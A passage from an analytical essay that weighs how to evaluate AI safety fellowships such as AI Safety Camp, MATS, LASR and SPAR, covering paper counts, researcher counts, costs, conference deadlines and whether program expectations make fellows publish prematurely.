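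For comparison, Arb estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that training one person for a year cost $53,000 and funding a researcher for a year cost $80,000. It tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was a slightly better use of money than funding a typical project. This conclusion depends on the field being short of researchers. Arb acknowledged that the field might instead be short of money to employ them, in which case another newcomer adds less.

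The organizers commissioned the assessment, and Ellen told readers to treat it with some skepticism. He said that Gavin Leech, an Arb co-founder, had deliberately stepped back and appointed Sam Holton, who had no connection to the camp, as the main evaluator. Holton's co-author, Misha Yagudin, had taken part in early editions of the camp. In its report, Arb also names Leech as a typical example of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, and AI Safety Camp later listed two founders of Arb among its alumni. These ties matter more for the survey than for the count of 8 in 101, which rests on publication records, though Holton and Yagudin still had to judge who had changed direction because of the camp.

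### The argument from papers

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, replied on January 25. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason. His argument about research had four parts, one of which he added in a follow-up comment on LessWrong:

1. The camp's recent editions had produced few papers. All but two on the list in its fundraising appeal dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two was in what he called a second-tier journal and the other was at a NeurIPS workshop. He counted 52 participants in the previous edition alone.
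2. Peer review is a basic check that work is "real", meaning that it is new, well explained and above some minimum standard.
3. A few people account for most of the impact, so the value of the research matters more than the number of researchers.
4. A funder should therefore look at the research that alumni of the last two years had gone on to produce. Kwa said he didn't have time to do this himself.

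He also doubted Ellen's ability to tell good research from bad, which gave him more reason to want a check from outside.

The list of papers is weak evidence of a decline. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus who worked at the safety organization Apollo Research and had just given the camp €5,000, pointed out that the list contained only eight papers since the first camp in 2018. Six came from the first four years and two from the next two. If the camp had produced papers at a constant rate, a list of eight would include two or fewer from the last two years almost half the time. The list is better evidence that the camp never produced many papers. Eight papers for the 251 participants in the first eight editions is about one for every 31 people, though the organizers may have listed only the ones they were proudest of.

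Peer review is a reasonable check for experiments on language models, where reviewers can ask for a missing comparison or a second dataset. Kwa limited the point to subjects that conferences already care about, and said interpretability was becoming one. Reviewers would be much less help with a plan for a lawsuit or a theory that few of them had studied, and the camp hosted both kinds of project.

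The camp's later figures support Kwa's view that a few people matter most. AI Safety Camp lists $1.4 million in grants to projects that began in its first nine editions, which had about 100 teams. Three of those projects received more than four-fifths of the money. One of the three, on policy proposals for high-risk AI, received $594,000.

Grants are a poor measure of quality, however. The second-largest total, $305,000, went to a project arguing that advanced AI can't be made safe, which appears to be the line of research Kwa considered unsound.

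If impact is this uneven, counting papers has the same weakness as counting researchers. A paper that starts a new line of research adds as much to the total as one that nobody reads. Kwa partly avoided this by asking where the papers had appeared, but a conference's reputation is only a rough guide to how much a paper will matter for safety. His proposal to assess what alumni go on to produce fits his premises much better than the list of papers does.

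### The organizers' replies

Ellen replied that the camp didn't steer participants towards selective journals or conferences, and he thought the papers on the list had been produced without anyone optimizing for papers. He argued that most of the safety research people now valued had first appeared without peer review, and asked Kwa to count posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as well. He linked to an overview of about 50 outputs from past camps.

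Including posts makes the count fairer to the camp, but someone then has to read them. Kwa said he had neither the time nor the expertise to judge work in so many areas, but he compared one camp post, on a way of making AI systems optimize less aggressively, with a post of his own that had taken nine weeks of full-time work. He thought the camp's post was slightly weaker and estimated that it had taken 24 full-time weeks. A member of the team replied that they had been beginners who spent much of their time learning, and that 12 to 15 weeks was closer because they had worked about ten hours a week. Kwa's estimate was therefore probably more than 50% too high, even though he knew the post well.

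Ellen did accept papers as a "sanity check". He would be concerned if later editions led to relatively fewer papers, grants and jobs than earlier ones, with better papers counting for more. He didn't say how large a fall would worry him or how long he would wait for papers to appear, so it is hard to know what result would have counted against the camp.

Linsefors made the stronger reply. She said that the list covers only what came directly out of camp projects, and that many alumni have published a good deal since. Her example was Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in 2021–22 and later co-founded Apollo Research. She argued that most of the camp's value comes from training. She agreed that a lack of very successful alumni would count heavily against the camp, but was less sure how far the successful ones would have got without it. She had asked Arb to interview some of them for a second report.

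She also defended admitting people whom more selective programs would turn down. She said that anyone who thinks MATS-style programs are enough would have to believe both that only the most talented people matter and that those programs never reject anyone worth accepting. She found the second belief absurd, and noted that some participants go on to MATS after the camp.

This answers much of Kwa's point about uneven impact. If a few people do most of the valuable work and selectors sometimes miss them, a cheap program that is easy to get into could be a good way to find them. Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS cost around $50,000. On those figures, the camp could take at least 16 people for the cost of one MATS fellow, so it could do well even if it very rarely found someone exceptional.

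Bushnaq may be one of the people such a program finds. He said there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without the camp, and that MATS could not have replaced it for him. But the thread naturally attracted grateful alumni. Linsefors mentioned one participant from the previous edition who regretted joining and thought the time would have been better spent learning other things. Arb's calculation leaves out this person's loss because it assumes that the camp harms no one.

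Camps can also serve purposes other than research output. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an uncommissioned evaluation by an independent researcher, says participants can learn as they would from a university class project, find out whether the work suits them, form groups that outlast the camp, and show future employers what they can do. Someone who finds out in three months that she dislikes policy research has benefited from the camp, but a count of papers or researchers wouldn't include her. One commenter in the 2024 thread said he had learned that policy research wasn't for him, while his research partner had become a professional researcher.

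### Two invented programs

Suppose two programs, Sprint and Apprentice, each spend $400,000 on 40 fellows. Sprint gives its fellows projects that mentors have designed in detail. They write 20 papers, and two of the fellows stay in alignment research. Apprentice lets its fellows choose their own questions and start again when a project fails. They write four papers, and eight of the fellows stay in the field. Suppose everyone who stays writes one paper every year after the program ends.

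| | Sprint | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the program | 20 | 4 |
| Cost per program paper | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Fellows who stay in research | 2 | 8 |
| Cost per fellow who stays | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| All papers after four more years | 28 | 36 |
| The same, leaving out later papers by people who would have joined the field anyway | 24 | 16 |

Sprint is five times as good as Apprentice at producing papers but a quarter as good at producing researchers. Including the papers participants write after the program seems to settle the matter in favor of Apprentice, whose total overtakes Sprint's after about two years and eight months.

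The last row reverses the result. When Arb looked closely at the 21 people who seemed to have become researchers after the camp, it credited the camp with 8 of them, or 38%. At the same rate, about one of Sprint's two researchers and three of Apprentice's eight became researchers because of the program. Apprentice then needs eight years to catch up with Sprint. A funder who expects advanced AI within five years would prefer Sprint, and one who thinks the field will need researchers for decades would prefer Apprentice.

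Sprint's papers need the same scrutiny. If its mentors designed the projects in detail, they might have found other people to carry them out. Suppose half of each program's papers would have appeared anyway. Each program would then have added 14 papers after four years.

In all these totals, every paper has the same value. Suppose one former Apprentice fellow writes a paper worth 30 ordinary ones. Apprentice's total in the last row rises from 16 to 45 if she is among the three who needed the program, but stays at 16 if she would have joined the field anyway. When impact is this concentrated, the judgment of a whole program can depend on what one person would have done without it, and averages over 40 fellows won't show that.

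Counting researchers also requires deciding whose work counts. Arb named a participant who went on to OpenAI's Superalignment team as one of AI Safety Camp's successful alumni, although it thought the camp had played only a small part. The camp's organizers consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance, yet the camp lists one among the positions its alumni have taken. Counting the jobs more carefully would not resolve this disagreement about whether the work makes AI safer.

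Arb still relied partly on papers when it counted people, since it identified new researchers by their first publication. This test would count a person who published once and then left the field but miss someone who did excellent unpublished work at a company. Arb also excluded follow-up work to camp projects, so it could miss a person who had spent years developing an idea she began at the camp. Bushnaq said his camp project was essentially still continuing at Apollo two years later, though Arb knew about him anyway from his survey answer.

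### Tracking what alumni go on to produce

Kwa and Linsefors agreed that counting alumni's later research was a good idea, but neither had time to do it. The count would include work missing from the camp's list of papers and show whether the people Arb counted had continued to do research. If knowledgeable reviewers also read the work, they could judge its quality, which Arb avoided doing because it found quality too hard to assess.

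Finding alumni's work takes fairly little effort but is easy to get wrong. Ellen's records showed two alumni at Apollo, but he found six, including both co-founders, when he went through LinkedIn profiles. Bushnaq told Ellen that the records also lacked a grant of about $125,000 to his own camp project. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, used AI tools to extract the data and a person's judgment to decide who worked in AI safety. It covered only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and it describes its results as directional.

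Reading the work costs much more. If finding everything one person has published takes half an hour, covering the 251 people from the first eight editions would take about 125 hours. That would cost around $5,500 at the $7,000 a month the camp budgeted for its organizers. If the search turned up 200 papers and posts, and two reviewers each spent two hours on every one, the reading would take 800 hours and cost $35,000 at the same rate. That is more than half the budget of a bare-bones camp, and qualified reviewers would probably charge more.

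A sample would be a better use of the money. For about $10,500, reviewers could read the 30 works that look most influential and 30 others chosen at random. The influential works would show whether the camp had helped produce anything important, and the random ones would show what a typical alumnus does. The evaluators could also ask people who know the strongest alumni whether the camp had changed their direction, because the alumni themselves may give it too much credit. These checks would not replace the comparison with near-miss applicants that the 2026 audit proposed.

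By the time alumni have produced enough to judge, the program may have changed. Arb tracked people from the fourth to sixth editions, but by the eighth the camp had started to rely on project leads who were often not established researchers. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought well of the fund's grants to earlier editions. When he looked at the leads and teams for a later edition, he found the leads markedly weaker than in past years and was excited by only a small fraction of the projects, so he recommended against funding it. He didn't have to wait for papers or careers, but his method depends heavily on one evaluator's taste. The camp later raised enough from other donors for a budget version of its tenth edition.

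## Whether the expectations push fellows to publish quickly

An applicant comparing these programs might worry that they make fellows rush. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Fellows must show work by a fixed date.
2. Public work helps them more than private work when they seek an extension, a grant or a job.
3. Conference reviewers usually reach a decision after the program has ended.
4. Forum posts and preprints are the forms of public work that fit into the time.
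5. So the programs' expectations make fellows publish sooner than they otherwise would.

Someone can accept the first four steps and still reject the last, because a fellow might have published just as quickly without a fellowship. She may be doing what most people in the field do, or trying to meet a conference deadline.

### Fixed dates and unfinished work

MATS fellows have a firm date for presenting their work at the symposium, but they haven't always needed a finished or public result. In summer 2023, MATS collected abstracts and slides on August 30, two days before the talks, and let fellows update the slides afterwards. Fellows could present incomplete results and unanswered questions. A fellow who thought her findings were dangerous to share could ask for a different arrangement and meet the deadline without putting anything online.

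The research plan put even less pressure on some fellows that summer. Fellows who already had funding, or didn't want to stay for the extension, sometimes neglected the plan. Some mentors told their fellows to make it a low priority and focus on the research.

The symposium has since become more public, with the March 2026 posters in an online gallery. But a fellow can still use her poster to report an unexplained failure, and she can claim less than she would in a paper.

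A fixed date may also influence which projects fellows choose. In summer 2023, about a third of the final projects at MATS were evaluations or demonstrations of what models do, and a fifth were in interpretability. One reader took these shares as a sign that MATS favored work with quick feedback and easily shown results over more speculative research. MATS replied that it mainly supports research on AI systems like today's, that frequent contact with experiments is valuable, and that the same cohort included several speculative agendas. The shares fit both views. If the reader was right, posting dates would reflect only part of the effect, since some fellows would have chosen a project in June partly because they could show it in August.

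### The value of a public record

A MATS fellow who wants to stay for the extension gains little from publishing first, since MATS bases its decision on her mentor's endorsement and a blind review of her milestones. In 2023, the extension began on September 18, only 17 days after the symposium, and MATS accepted 25 of the 33 fellows who applied. Most of them probably had little to show by then except a plan, a talk and their mentor's support. Publishing early could even be awkward under the current system, since a reviewer who has read a fellow's post may recognize her project.

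Public work matters more for jobs, which is why LASR Labs promises its fellows a published result. At the start and end of its summer 2023 program, MATS asked fellows what obstacles they faced to a successful career in alignment research. Fewer fellows reported each obstacle at the end than at the start, except for publication record and software engineering experience. By the end, 75% saw their publication record as an obstacle, more than any other.

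MATS suggested that fellows had discovered obstacles they had underestimated, noticed this one more after overcoming others, or turned to careers with different obstacles. On a scale from 1 to 10, mentors rated their support for continuing the research at 7 or higher for 94% of fellows, but the fellows apparently didn't think a mentor's good opinion would be enough.

The 75% figure is good evidence of what fellows believed three years ago, but not of how employers chose between them. It also fits badly with the claim that MATS made them publish quickly. If most of the cohort had published during the program, fewer should have worried about their record at the end. Some may have posted a preprint and still felt they needed more, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 75%.

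Newer evidence is less direct. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Neel Nanda (2025) acknowledges "real career incentives around getting published", although he says his own position lets him put scientific value first. The belief that publications matter has probably lasted, but MATS would have to ask a 2026 cohort the same question to show whether it is still as common.

### The conference calendar

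The main machine learning conferences take longer to review a paper than most fellows have for the whole project. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set a deadline of May 6 and announced decisions on September 24, 141 days later. ICML plans to take 101 days for 2027, from January 22 to May 3. ICLR plans to take 82 days, from September 25 to December 16, 2026, down from the 120 it scheduled in the previous cycle.

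A MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks (70 to 84 days), and LASR's next round lasts 89 days. A fellow in a 12-week program would have to submit a paper to ICLR in the first two or three days to get a decision before the program ended. She could only do that if she had finished the research before she arrived.

Workshops are much faster. NeurIPS allows 31 days between its suggested submission date and the last date for decisions. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* allows 25 days for 2027, and ICML allowed 21 in 2026. Individual workshops can set earlier or later submission dates than those suggested.

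The last two columns of the table show when papers are due relative to the MATS program of June to August 2026 and the LASR round of January 11 to April 9, 2027.

| Venue | Papers due | Decisions by | For a MATS fellow | For a LASR team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main conference | May 6, 2026 | September 24, 2026 | About a month before the start | Eight months before the start |
| NeurIPS 2026, workshops | August 29, 2026 (suggested) | September 29, 2026 | In the last days | Four months before the start |
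| ICLR 2027, main conference | September 25, 2026 | December 16, 2026 | About four weeks after the end | Three and a half months before the start |
| ICML 2027, main conference | January 22, 2027 | May 3, 2027 | Nearly five months after the end | In the second week |
| ICLR 2027, workshops | February 1, 2027 (suggested) | February 26, 2027 | Five months after the end | After two weeks of research |
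| ICML 2027, workshops | Not announced; April 24 in 2026 | Not announced; May 15 in 2026 | About eight months after the end | Probably two to six weeks after the end |
| NeurIPS 2027, main conference | Not announced; May 6 in 2026 | Not announced; September 24 in 2026 | About eight months after the end | About four weeks after the end, if the dates repeat |

The range for the ICML workshops reflects a change in the conference dates. In 2026 the suggested deadline for authors was April 24, 73 days before the conference opened. The 2027 conference opens on July 31, so the same interval would put the deadline at May 19.

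No main-conference decision on research done during either program could arrive before that program ended. Workshops are a partial exception, since a MATS fellow could submit to a NeurIPS workshop in the last days of August and hear back within about a month. For a LASR team, the ICLR workshops come too soon and the ICML workshops probably too late, but the team may find another conference with a suitable date in March.

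Most MATS fellows continue into an extension, which gives them time to get reviewers' decisions before they leave, though not before the main program ends. A fellow who stays from mid-September to mid-March can submit to ICLR, get the decision in December and, if the paper is rejected, revise it in time for ICML. With a 12-month extension, she would also be there for ICML's decision. In 2023, MATS already expected fellows to use the four-month extension to turn their projects into what were "usually their first publications".

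ICLR allows papers that are already on arXiv, so a fellow can have a public record without waiting for the reviewers. Slow review is therefore a reason not to rely on a conference alone, but it doesn't explain posting a paper before it's ready.

Conference deadlines can themselves make fellows hurry. The main deadlines for these conferences are 15 to 20 weeks apart. A MATS fellow who finished in August had about four weeks to prepare for ICLR, and if she missed that deadline, she had to wait another 17 weeks for ICML. She might well rush in September, when MATS no longer required anything from her. Extension fellows in 2024 worked towards conference deadlines in much the same way.

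ICLR gives newcomers a reason to wait. It keeps every submission public under the authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn papers, so a fellow who submits a weak paper to meet the September deadline may have to explain it to an employer years later. In its call for papers, ICLR asks first-time submitters to keep working if they aren't completely certain that everything in the paper is correct, and invites experienced authors to send their "slow science".

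### When mentors say to write up

A fellow usually doesn't decide alone when to publish. In the megastream at MATS, each project's primary mentor makes the main decisions about its milestones. Nanda and Ethan Perez of Anthropic, who have supervised many newcomers, have published advice that a fellow can use to judge when to start writing.

Perez wants his collaborators to work fast. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), his description of success gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 5% to clear communication. A collaborator who is doing very well can discuss an idea with him one day and tell him the next whether it worked. LASR refers applicants to this advice when it explains how it judges research ability.

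This advice is about running experiments, and Perez is more patient about papers. He expects writing one for arXiv to take two to four weeks or more, with first-time authors towards the longer end. Four weeks is 40% of a ten-week program. Much of the writing time goes on new experiments, because authors often discover while writing that their main results leave something unclear.

Perez also tells junior researchers that they are "almost never actually scooped", meaning that another team rarely publishes the same result first. Newcomers tend to think other people's work is closer to their own than it is. If they are scooped, he recommends that they treat the other paper as a gift, since they can compare the two sets of results and move on to a newer question. Fear of being scooped could make a researcher publish early in any job, so a fellow's hurry to publish is not necessarily due to the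 fellowship.

Nanda thinks a researcher could start writing a paper once she has learned something insightful and can explain it to someone else. He suggests that she list what she has learned, show the list to another person if she can, and consider how comfortable she would be defending each result and why anyone else would care. He admits that beginners find this hard to judge and tells them to ask someone more experienced.

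Nanda warns researchers to check that their evidence is correct before writing the paper and, if possible, to rebuild the critical experiments in a different way. Ideally, they would verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them. He thinks many published papers are "basically false or wildly misleading", so he doesn't regard publication as a sign that someone has done these checks.

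Suppose a MATS fellow wants to follow both mentors' advice and publish a paper by the end of a ten-week program. She checks six of her eight experiments by rebuilding them, which takes a day each, or a little over a week in total. If she then writes for three weeks, she has to finish the original experiments before the end of week six, about a week after the research plan is due. She could do this with a small project that worked immediately, but most fellows would have to skip some checks, publish something shorter or finish the paper later.

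Some mentors don't want their fellows to aim for a publication at all. MATS acknowledged in 2023 that producing good research can be in tension with a fellow's development, and that some mentors explicitly played down outputs so that fellows would change direction often and develop better research taste. MATS expected more of its impact to come from fellows' later work than from what they produced in the program.

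A mentor's approval is a less reliable check when the mentor hasn't seen the details. About half of the summer 2023 fellows said their mentor discussed only the high-level aspects of their projects. Mentors like these can judge whether a claim is plausible and whether the experiment could support it, but they probably won't find a mistake in the code unless it makes the result look strange.

### Quick and premature write-ups

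A write-up is quick if it appears soon after the result, and premature if the author publishes a claim before she has good enough evidence for it. Whether it is premature depends on how much she claims as well as how long she waits.

Suppose the fellow with the lie detector finds on Monday that her classifier correctly labels 90% of 500 new statements on one model. By Thursday she has rerun the test, read through the classifier's mistakes and posted the result with her code. She writes that the classifier worked on one model and one dataset, and that she hasn't tried any others. A careful reader would have little to object to, even though she published quickly.

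Another fellow gets the same result but takes far longer, spending six months on a paper claiming that classifiers can detect when language models lie. He never notices that the false statements in his dataset are longer on average than the true ones. His paper is still premature because his classifier may only be measuring length.

According to Nanda's advice on wording claims, an author needs less evidence to say that something happened at least once, or that the evidence is only suggestive, than to say that it happens generally. Stronger claims make papers more interesting, so a fellow looking for a job may be tempted to make one.

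The best reason to publish quickly is that other people may find the mistake. If the second fellow had posted a short note in the first week, a reader might have asked about the length of the statements, and he could have saved most of the six months. A note also gives him something to show an employer in the autumn. By then he may have lost access to the program's computing budget, his teammates may have new jobs, and he may have forgotten how parts of the code work. Fellows who leave the field or change subject often never write up their work unless they do it quickly.

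Fellows could get some of this feedback without publishing. Nanda finds it much easier to comment on a list of bullet points than on eight pages of dense prose, and says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up. Fellows can therefore write early, show the draft to a few people and publish later. But they would miss comments from strangers, and a private draft does little for their record.

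The case against quick publication is that it leaves less time for checks, some of which are very valuable. Suppose a fellow tests 20 versions of a classifier, none of which works. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by luck. If she posts that version the same evening, she publishes a false result. If she instead spent another day testing it on new statements, there would be a 95% chance that it would fail.

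Nanda makes a similar point with figures from psychology. In a study of 103 attempts to repeat earlier findings, 74% succeeded when the original p-value was 0.005 or lower, and 28% when it was between 0.005 and 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.) The exact percentages may not apply to experiments on language models, which are different and often cheaper to repeat. The lower cost also means that a fellow who has just found a marginal result usually has little excuse for not repeating the experiment.

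How much harm a publication deadline does depends on what fellows skip to meet it. Skipping a month of polishing figures probably does little harm, but skipping the day it takes to rerun the best classifier could leave a false claim in the paper.

### A MATS fellow, a LASR team and a SPAR fellow

A MATS fellow from summer 2026 has already presented her work. If she submitted it to a NeurIPS workshop at the end of August, she should have had an answer by September 29. If she submitted it to ICLR, she will see the reviews on November 5. If she stays for the extension, she has months to improve the paper, and her place in the extension didn't depend on publishing it.

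The argument is stronger for a fellow who leaves in August without a job. She starts applying in September, when her only public work may be a poster. A forum post would help her, or a preprint if she can finish one without the program's computing budget. But some of the quarter or so of fellows who don't continue leave because they already have a job or a doctorate to return to, so the group under real pressure is smaller.

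LASR's design makes the argument nearly true for its teams. The round ends on April 9, 2027, and the team has agreed to submit a paper. The team will probably post a preprint, because no workshop or conference in the calendar has a convenient deadline. If writing takes the four weeks that Perez expects of beginners, the team has eight weeks for experiments. Without LASR, the team's members could have worked on the same question until summer.

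The team has to write the paper quickly to meet the deadline, but it is well placed to avoid a premature one. Four people can rebuild the six experiments from the earlier example in a day and a half, and someone who didn't write the original code is more likely to notice an error in it. LASR also reports good results from later review, with three papers from past teams at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025 and a best paper award at an ICML workshop that year. LASR chose these highlights for its applicants, and the teams may have revised the papers heavily, so a typical first draft could be much weaker.

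SPAR itself puts much less of this pressure on its fellows, since they can describe unfinished work in their reports and on a Demo Day poster. The spring 2026 round ended on May 16, ten days after the NeurIPS deadline, so a team would have had to submit its paper while still finishing the project. NeurIPS workshop papers were due around August 29, 15 weeks after the round ended. Four people working ten hours a week each could have put in another 600 hours by then, more than the roughly 460 an average team puts in during the round.

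The people who would put in those 600 hours no longer have a program to keep them working. Some fellows will start a job or sit exams in May, and the mentor may have moved on to another project. SPAR's light requirements could therefore have the opposite effect from the one in the argument, leaving a good result in a report because nobody had to publish it. A SPAR fellow who hopes to enter a selective full-time program next has more reason to finish the paper, but that pressure comes from the next program.

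### What posting dates could show

People in the field posted unreviewed research before most of these programs existed. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, the year of the first AI Safety Camp, and MATS's first cohort began in the winter of 2021–22. A newcomer who learns from researchers with this habit would probably post her work early even without joining a fellowship.

The 2024 MATS alumni survey is still the best evidence that the program speeds up publication, but it doesn't show that the program's expectations were responsible. A fellow with a good mentor, plenty of compute and 40 free hours a week will finish experiments sooner, so she can publish sooner without rushing. It's also unclear what publishing "sooner" means for alumni who might not have published at all without MATS.

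To separate these effects, an evaluator would need to know when the main experiments ended and when the write-up appeared. Suppose 30 fellows and 30 other junior researchers start similar projects with the same mentors in the same week. The table gives invented averages for each group.

| | Fellows | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Last main experiment | Week 11 | Week 20 |
| First public write-up | Week 14 | Week 30 |
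| Time between them | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |

The fellows publish 16 weeks earlier. Nine of those weeks come from finishing the experiments sooner, so only the other seven could reflect pressure to publish, and some of those may come from help with writing. The evaluator could get the publication dates from arXiv and the forums and estimate when the experiments ended from the dates in a project's code or from the mentor's notes.

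Finding 30 suitable people outside the programs would be hard. Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff, as the audit proposes, would help, but rejected applicants may work on different topics, or stop doing research and so have no posting date to compare.

MATS's autumn 2026 cohort offers an easier test, because its program ends on December 4, ten weeks after ICLR's deadline and seven weeks before ICML's. If the end of the program drives publication, the cohort's posts and preprints should cluster in late November and early December. If conference deadlines matter more, preprints should cluster in late January. The summer cohort is less useful because it ends close to the submission dates for ICLR and the NeurIPS workshops.

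A cluster of publications in December wouldn't by itself show that the expectations push fellows to publish quickly, since ten-week projects that start together often finish together. The evaluator could compare fellows who leave on December 4 with those who stay. If those who leave publish much sooner after their last experiment, the need for a public record is a likely cause, though they may also have smaller projects.

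Later versions of the fellows' papers can show whether they published too soon, which posting dates can't. ArXiv keeps every version, so reviewers could compare the first with the latest and count the claims withdrawn or weakened. If fellows published seven weeks sooner but corrected no more of their claims than other junior researchers did, the deadline would have made them quicker without making their work noticeably less reliable.
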